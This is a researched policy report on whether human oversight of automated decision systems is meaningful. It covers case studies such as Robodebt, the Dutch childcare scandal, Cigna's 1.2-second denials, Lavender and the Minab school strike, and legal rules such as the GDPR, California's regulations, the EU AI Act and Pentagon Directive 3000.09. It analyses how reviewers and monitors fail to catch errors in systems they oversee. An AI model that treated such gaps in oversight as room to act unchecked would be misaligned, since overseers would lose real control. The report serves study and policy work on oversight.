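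President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and displaced workers, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. Introducing a bill takes little effort, though, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation resulted from the change of president and had little to do with fear of extinction.

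Attention and funding for present harms did not obviously decline either. Google searches for Bender, Buolamwini and other critics of present harms were about as frequent, or more frequent, after extinction became a news story in spring 2023. Searches for copyright were a possible exception. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants that year to organisations working on present harms, and in November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT had just increased interest in everything to do with AI, so the critics might have gained even more without the talk of extinction, and because foundations often decide on grants many months ahead.

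More recent agendas suggest that economic growth and industrial rivalry may draw more attention away from rules for everyday AI than autonomous weapons do, though this may not hold more widely. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a G7 summit in June 2026 at which leaders called for age-appropriate chatbots for children and for action against AI-generated child abuse images. The other talks on AI centred on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit software, by 16 months. In the African documents that Iluobe and Selvan coded, the competing priority was economic development.

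### What 1,500 submissions asked the UN for

Before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the United Nations asked governments, companies, academics, technical experts and civil society what they wanted from it. Davison (2026), in *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, reports that organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, data and computing power to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, and more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

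These results sound like an opinion poll, but the form worked differently. It appears in the submission by the OECD (2026), an intergovernmental organisation made up mostly of rich countries. Respondents read a list of seven themes and ticked at most four that reflected their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". The themes were:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
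- AI's social, economic, cultural and other implications
- compatibility between different countries' rules
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, data and models

Respondents didn't have to rank the themes, so "ranked first" probably means "ticked most often". A government could tick both capacity-building and safety, so ticking the first doesn't show that it cared little about the second. The ranking also doesn't show the margin, which could have been a few ticks or several hundred.

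The phrase "by your entity" may also lead an organisation to name the subjects it works on, which may not be the ones it considers most important for the world. The OECD explained that its selection reflected what it could contribute. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, ticked four themes and recommended its own database of enforcement actions under EU digital law in several of its answers (CFG's *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). This is normal in a consultation, where respondents are often also offering their services.

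"Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is the broadest of the seven labels, which probably helped it. CFG described it as an umbrella over its other three choices. Someone afraid of an AI takeover could tick it, as could someone who wants a hospital's diagnostic software properly tested. Respondents' ideas of a safe system can differ widely. For example, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, asked for "no nonsense" about AI as an existential threat and wanted governments to treat AI as a product whose makers owe due diligence and can be liable in court. The popularity of the safety theme is therefore not evidence that most groups put catastrophic risks before everyday ones.

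### Who answers a consultation

People who answer a consultation choose themselves, whereas a pollster chooses a sample to resemble the population. Respondents are mostly people whose work already involves the subject. They have to hear about the consultation, see some point in taking part and find time for a long form with a 300-word limit on each answer. A parent wrongly accused of benefit fraud is unlikely to do that, although an organisation may do it on the parent's behalf. Companies have their own representatives, such as CCIA (2026), a technology industry association that used its submission to ask that industry take part on an equal footing with governments.

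More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent the largest share, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Self-selection therefore did not produce a Western bias, and the consultation is a better guide than most documents on AI governance to what organised groups outside the rich countries want. But because the 1,500 submissions were self-selected rather than randomly sampled, they cannot be used to estimate what share of any country's population holds a view.

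The governments' preference for capacity-building is fairly easy to explain, since most UN members are developing countries. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States and China hold about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Governments that share the remaining tenth put access to AI ahead of restraints on it. Access was also the common theme of governments' statements at the dialogue, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. But governments were divided on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention rights, dignity or freedom.

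Capacity-building and protection from everyday harm overlap more than the ranking suggests. If a ministry has no staff who can audit an algorithm, it will not discover that its benefit software singles out foreigners, whatever the law requires. The scientific panel considers both access to AI and the ability to govern it part of the divide between countries.

The consultation is less useful on weapons and human control. None of the seven themes was military, so respondents could not rank autonomous weapons against welfare algorithms. When asked about missing topics, CFG raised defence and complained that the dialogue was not connected to parallel talks on it at NATO and in the UN's disarmament committee.

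The list included human oversight, but only in a single option with transparency and accountability. A patient group that wants a doctor to make every diagnosis would choose that option, as would a bank that lets software refuse loans and has a person review complaints, or a campaigner who only wants the software's error rates published. To find out which of these arrangements people want, a pollster would have to ask about one decision at a time and specify whether a human makes it, approves it or only hears appeals.

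## Investigations of harm where a human was formally in charge

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a debt-collection scheme, known as Robodebt, in which software made most of the decisions and people mainly heard complaints afterwards. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication that covered the official inquiry.

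### Robodebt and the missing check

People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because their payments depended on it. As Information Age explains, the welfare department looked for overpayments using the tax office's yearly figures from employers. The software divided a person's yearly pay by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked for an explanation. Anyone who didn't reply, or no longer had the payslips, could get a bill calculated from the average.

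Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no income for those six months. Her pay for the tax year is A$13,000, which the software averages to A$500 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), she appears to have been overpaid A$200 a fortnight and to owe A$2,600. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the inquiry, notes in The Conversation that students were especially likely to be affected by this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

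Before Robodebt, staff followed up a mismatch themselves, for instance by asking the employer for records. The scheme left that work to the person on benefits. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) found that averaging as the department used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. The commission, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, also called the removal of "the human element" a "key factor in the harm it did".

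That is probably the strongest official finding in favour of keeping a human in the loop. But a caseworker told to average the woman's income would have sent her the same bill. To help her, the caseworker would have needed her payslips, time to read them and permission to ignore the formula.

Members of the administrative appeals tribunal did have that permission. They repeatedly struck down averaged debts, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department did not appeal, so those cases never reached a court that could have ruled on the method for everyone, and the department kept averaging other people's income. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, the month the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful.

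Blame mostly went to senior people. The Standard reported that the commissioner referred several of them for possible civil or criminal action in a chapter that the government kept sealed. In 2024, a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

At the Dutch tax authority, unlike in Robodebt, an official reviewed each claim that the risk model flagged. These officials could ask parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, and the authority could stop the benefit in the meantime. If parents could not prove part of their costs, the authority usually reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Parents it accused of intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

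The official could therefore read the family's papers but was given no reason for the score and could not see the families the model had passed over, so even a careful review could not correct a biased selection. Suppose there are equal numbers of Dutch and foreign families, and one family in ten in each group has a signature missing. If staff check 1,000 foreign families and 200 Dutch ones, they will find about 100 faulty files among the foreign families and 20 among the Dutch. Each finding is accurate, but the totals make foreign families look five times as likely to have a faulty file.

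Some accusations did not come from the model. In one investigation, the authority suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to hundreds of families who used it. Neither better software nor a better explanation of the score would have helped those families.

In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, and later fined it €2.75 million. That December a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts for an "unprecedented injustice". The courts could have overturned the repayment demands, but the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, though Rutte returned to office after the next election. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation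 into the tax authority.

### Mass sign-off at a health insurer

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters relied on internal company records and interviews with former employees.

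The system, called PXDX, checks the test or treatment on a bill against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. It marks mismatched claims for denial and sends them to a company doctor, who signs off on them in batches. Former company doctors said they saw no patient files, and one said that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and defended this as efficient.

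A person who approves 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has 28.8 seconds for each, without breaks. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, one person can review 96 a day, and reviewing 1,000 would take more than ten people. At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken its doctors about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, or roughly 3,000 every working day.

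Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because review comes after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. Ron Howrigon, a former executive, replied that Cigna had been paying these claims before. One internal presentation supports him. In 2014 Cigna was paying for one nerve test without review, and it estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

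None of this is a legal finding. Maryland's insurance regulator said only that if the doctors were rubber-stamping, they would have a hard time complying with state law. Two policyholders then sued in California, alleging that Cigna had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that the state requires. Their complaint, as The Hospitalist describes it, uses the same figure of 1.2 seconds, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

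Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary. Few patients go that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

It is not known how many of the other denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee questioning Cigna noted that patients on its Medicare plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Those figures come from a different process, and patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so one can't conclude that 80% of PXDX denials were mistakes.

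### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. The investigation was based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war.

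By their account, the army checked a sample, found Lavender right about 90% of the time and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This check catches some mistakes because the armed groups have few women, but it misses a man listed because he shares a name with a fighter or has inherited a fighter's phone.

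If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. This doesn't estimate wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and its attacks also killed many people who were not on it.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Scientific American's *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article, calls Lavender an "AI-powered database", which would fit either description. The important disagreement is over whether these independent examinations took place. The army's rules can't settle this, because an officer who is required to examine a target may still spend only 20 seconds on it. Time logs might settle it, but they are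 not public.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 dead, 120 of them children. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites Iranian officials, who say more than 175 children and teachers died.

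The US military planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations, in which a user selects a target the software has detected, compares the available weapons by time and distance, and orders the strike. By that description, a person approves every attack.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. New walls had separated it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the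 entry. Senator Tim Kaine complained to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school also had a public website.

People close to the events disagree about how much Maven had to do with the strike. For *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026) in March that the compound had probably been on a human-made target list for years and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Without an older image to compare with the new one, the reviewers had little reason for doubt. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because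 software can compare images pixel by pixel and search the internet.

In July CNN reported a more damaging version, in which senior officers had received repeated warnings that the target data were out of date. According to Common Dreams, sources said the officers ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency".

Bloomberg then reported in September on the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, gives the fullest retelling, and *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) agrees on the main causes. Investigators blamed old intelligence, too much reliance on AI, and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. The team responsible for the region had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it had reviewed the site. Maven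 had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some personnel reportedly expected it to flag old intelligence, but it did not.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. The new feature suggests that such a check was feasible, though it doesn't show that Palantir was to blame.

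These accounts can be reconciled. People may have put the school on the list long before Maven existed, and Maven may still have helped move it to a strike faster than anyone could check it. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff relied on the software to catch old data, while its maker considered that the customer's job. Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output, but these staff would have been trusting the software to make a check it was apparently not built to make.

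American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams worked at once, unlike Cigna's doctors, and some of the targets had been on lists for years. The Decoder reports that US doctrine includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, and that it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

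Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the strike. Early findings in March pointed to an American missile, and Human Rights Watch (2026) said the strike broke the laws of war and "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Iran calls it a war crime. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who directs the war effort, had called the investigation complex because, he said, the school was on an active missile base. In July a Pentagon official said the inquiry was continuing. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the defence secretary's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly finished findings until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

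### Who takes the blame

Palantir has an interest in blaming the analysts, while the officers who ordered the strike have an interest in blaming the software. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes one way such disputes end. She compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

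The usual example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had programmed a one-second delay before its own system reacted to an emergency. The alarm sounded about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, too late for anyone to respond.

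Vasquez had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and the board named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also faulted Uber for poor safety planning and for doing too little about operators' tendency to stop paying attention. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

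Elish's idea fits the Uber case in Tempe, where there was one operator with a camera pointed at her face, better than it fits most of the others. In Australia and the Netherlands, the public blamed ministers and senior officials, and the caseworkers mostly received little attention. In Minab, so many people handled the target that it is hard to say who the nearest human was.

In a large organisation, the greater danger may be that no one is held responsible. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" can make a system sound safe without anyone specifying what the human does. They cite Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms and warns that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the results. Cigna's denial letters show how this could work. A doctor's signature implied a medical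 judgement, and most patients could not tell how long the doctor had spent on it.

### What incident databases count

Several organisations keep lists of AI failures to look beyond single cases. The AI Incident Database collects them mainly from press reports. Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on that database, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Much of the recent growth comes from fabricated videos, voices and images, typically used in scams, impersonation and sexual abuse. Self-driving cars and face recognition were more prominent in earlier years. Military targeting and welfare decisions make up only a small part of the database.

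These figures are a poor guide to which harms are most common. The database counts events, so Robodebt, with more than 400,000 victims, is one incident, and so is a single fake video of a politician. An incident also has to make the news to be counted. The target of a fake video can usually see it, but someone whose loan application was rejected by software may never learn that software was involved. A rising total may mean more harm, wider use of AI or more journalists looking for stories about it.

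A list of incidents can't be more certain about causes than the articles it is based on. In its entry on Minab (incident 1492), the AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page says only that the system was "reportedly implicated". But OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an entry that software generated in April from news articles, states that Maven's recommendations led to civilian deaths, including at the school. Albergotti had published the opposite account a month earlier.

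### Why cases can't give a failure rate

When a caseworker notices a false debt and cancels it, nobody opens a royal commission, so investigations tend to leave out the mistakes that human reviewers catch. Suppose one agency's software makes 100 serious mistakes a year and its reviewers catch 95, while another's makes five and its reviewers catch none. Each agency has five scandals, and someone who studies only the scandals will think human review is equally useless at both.

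The analyst who spotted the school in 2019 did a reviewer's job well. If the note had reached the target database, the military would have taken the school off its list, and the public would probably never have heard of the note or the mistake. The armed forces may know of many such corrections, but outsiders can't count them. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, complains that even basic information about how well the Pentagon's AI works is not public.

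These cases show what a reviewer needs. Before the Minab strike, someone needed to see a recent image, and at Cigna the doctors needed to open the file. Robodebt's victims needed an official who could reject the formula as well as the individual debt. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is whether anyone checks the results afterwards, whoever made the decision. An agency could do this by recording how often its reviewers overrule the software, then checking a random sample of cases to see whether the reviewer or the software was right.

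## What laws and policies mean by human oversight

The wording of the law determines whether a doctor signing 50 denials in ten seconds counts as human oversight. European data protection law focuses mostly on whether a person took part in the decision, while the EU's AI Act focuses on what that person is able to do. US policy on weapons gives more discretion to the armed forces, which must allow for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force.

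### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously, such as refusing them a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

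Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and an employee clicks "refuse", the bank can argue that a human made the decision and that Article 22 doesn't apply. Wilson and colleagues point out that the applicant then also loses the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions, and they expect the vast majority of AI systems to fall outside it. European data protection authorities anticipated the bank's argument and issued guidance that a token gesture does not count and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts do not have to follow this guidance.

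In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision. If SCHUFA had been right, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the lender, which did not have one.

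The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even when an employee must approve the loan.

The court did not put a number on "strongly". A high rate of agreement between staff and a score proves little by itself. If a bank's staff refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, they may be deferring to the score, or they may be reading every file carefully and finding that the score is almost always right. It is also unclear whether the ruling would have helped the Dutch families. Officials there based their decisions on the papers, so a court could have found that the repayment demand did not draw strongly on the score.

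### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has put a definition of human involvement into the rules themselves. Its regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply. They cover decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care in which technology replaces a human decision-maker or "substantially" replaces one, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. A human is involved only if that person:

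- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output along with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The Cigna doctors described by ProPublica had the authority this list requires but did not do the review. Their case is only an illustration, because California's privacy law exempts much medical information. The definition is stricter than the word "solely" because it requires the person to do some work on each case, but it does not require that work to catch any mistakes.

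A business whose technology replaces the human must tell people before using it and explain on request how it reached a decision about them. It must often let them opt out too, though in many cases it can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. None of these duties apply if a qualified human is involved from the start. This exemption gives companies a reason to pay for real reviews, but it also means that applicants may never learn that software scored them. The rules cover businesses, not government agencies, so they would not have applied to a scheme like Robodebt.

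### The abilities listed in the AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (*Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of liability for failed oversight, Bauer (2026) summarises Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that a human be present. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but this summary matches the text.

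Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies each ability to an official who checks benefit claims that a model has flagged.

| Ability | In a benefit check |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Know how often the model is wrong, and about whom |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a flag is not evidence of fraud |
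| Interpret the output correctly | See which facts raised the score |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Clear a family despite a high score |
| Interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Halt the flagging when something goes wrong |

The Dutch officials lacked the third ability because the system gave them no reasons. The second, awareness of automation bias, is an odd legal requirement because a person can know about the bias and still have it. A provider could comply by displaying a warning on the screen, but experiments are needed to find out whether such warnings work.

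The Act is much stricter about one use, identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although these are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

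Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the system appears to present a risk, the deployer must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, and it must tell people when a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses makes or helps make decisions about them. A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on most of these systems, even if a human made the final decision. This right fills much of the gap that Wilson and colleagues found in the GDPR.

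Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. An employer could train its reviewers, give them full authority to overrule the software and still assign each one 3,000 files a day. A regulator might find that this breaches the duty to support reviewers, but the Act does not settle the point. Bauer adds that a regulator can easily check whether an organisation assigned and trained somebody, but not whether that person can catch a mistake.

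Hiring software shows another limit. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a checklist for applying the Act to a hiring system. The system extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers it can compare, scores each applicant and draws up a shortlist. Human resources staff make the final decision. However much authority recruiters have, if they see only the shortlist, they can reject anyone on it but cannot consider a good applicant whom the software left off. Punzi and colleagues also found that a firm that builds such a system on another company's general-purpose model may not be able to get the technical details it needs to show that it complies. The employer then has less information for overseeing the system.

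Under Article 6(3), some systems with a listed use are exempt from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as Bauer reports, a company can't take a system out of the category by adding a person who can't in practice overturn its output.

### The new dates

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, credit, education and welfare. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, delayed the start for these uses to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the start for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the National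 Law Review.

The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have raised the cost of complying. The law left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26 still sets the stricter requirement that overseers have the necessary competence.

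The treatment of older systems may matter more than the 16-month delay. A high-risk system that was on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model rather than the individual copy, so a company that sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can still sell it to other employers in 2029. Neither the company nor those employers will have the high-risk duties as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. A welfare agency could therefore run an existing fraud score for more than three and a half years from now before Article 14 applies to it.

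### Approving each decision or correcting the process

Baum and Laux distinguish between a human "gate", who must approve every decision, and a human "switch", who can correct a process that runs without them. The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR requires a gate. They read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring a switch, and argue that a well-designed switch can protect people better than a gate.

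A person who must approve every decision can be a weaker safeguard than someone who oversees the process from outside. The approver's job is to keep cases moving, and they see them one at a time. Someone outside the process can compare many cases, concentrate on the doubtful ones and change how the system works. In the Dutch case, an auditor who compared the families the model flagged with those it passed over might have found the biased selection in a week.

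Baum and Laux divide correction into three kinds by when it happens. A supervisor can watch a system and step in before a decision takes effect. A reviewer can go through last week's logs and fix the system for the future, though too late to help the people already affected. Someone can also set limits in advance, such as the largest payment a program may make, and revise them after seeing how it behaves. Baum and Laux think this last kind may still work for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

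If an overworked supervisor with a switch stops paying attention, every decision goes through and nothing looks wrong. An overworked approver's failure is easier to notice because decisions stop and a backlog builds up. For this reason, Baum and Laux count supervisors as overseers only if they are "systematically prepared" and able to reduce the risks substantially.

Their reading of Article 14 is open to question. The Act singles out automation bias in systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, and in those systems the person is often a gate. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, like a recruiter who makes each hiring decision and is also supposed to notice when the software goes wrong. But they consider this a conflict of interest that designers must address. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level, or having the system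 flag when the person's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

### Human judgment and meaningful human control over weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The best-known national policy on such systems is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

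The directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. The United States told other governments in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment over the use of force is not the same as manual control of the weapon. Under the directive, it can be enough for a commander to study an area, conclude that an attack there would be lawful and set limits on the attack before launching a weapon that later picks its own target.

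Most of the safeguards apply before a weapon is used. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as human-supervised defences that protect bases and ships from sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it for urgent military need. In June 2026 the US government ordered an update of the directive. The new text could keep the phrase about human judgment but still make significant changes, such as exempting more weapons from the review.

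Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced around 2013. In 2015 the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that it might involve three conditions. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively. The officer who, in +972's account, approved targets in 20 seconds without looking at the intelligence would not meet the first two conditions.

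The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more demanding account in 2018. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people in charge and to the relevant facts around it, a condition they call "tracking". Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it. Tracking depends on how a weapon behaves, not on whether a person operates it directly. A weapon that reliably called off its attack when children appeared would meet this condition better than a remotely controlled one whose operator couldn't see them.

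"Control" need not mean more human involvement than "judgment" does. The two terms differ mainly in who decides how much is enough. Under the directive, the Pentagon judges what is appropriate for its own weapons. Supporters of meaningful human control want a common minimum, which negotiators have tried to spell out in treaty drafts. Wilson and colleagues cite the philosopher Linda Eggert, who raises problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility with the phrase "meaningful human control". Different people may be needed to address these problems. In Minab, the person with the up-to-date information needed to comply with the laws of war may not have been the person a court could name as responsible.

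### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* is the most influential criticism of these rules in civilian government. Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials keep the discretion to overrule the software, and others included measures, such as explanations and training, to make the human's role "meaningful". All of them rested on the assumption "that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making" (Green, quoted by Wilson and colleagues).

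Green argued that the assumption is false. In experiments, people had followed bad advice, overruled good advice and often couldn't tell the two apart. Explanations did not reliably help. If Green is right, a law that requires an official to catch a model's errors requires something most officials can't do.

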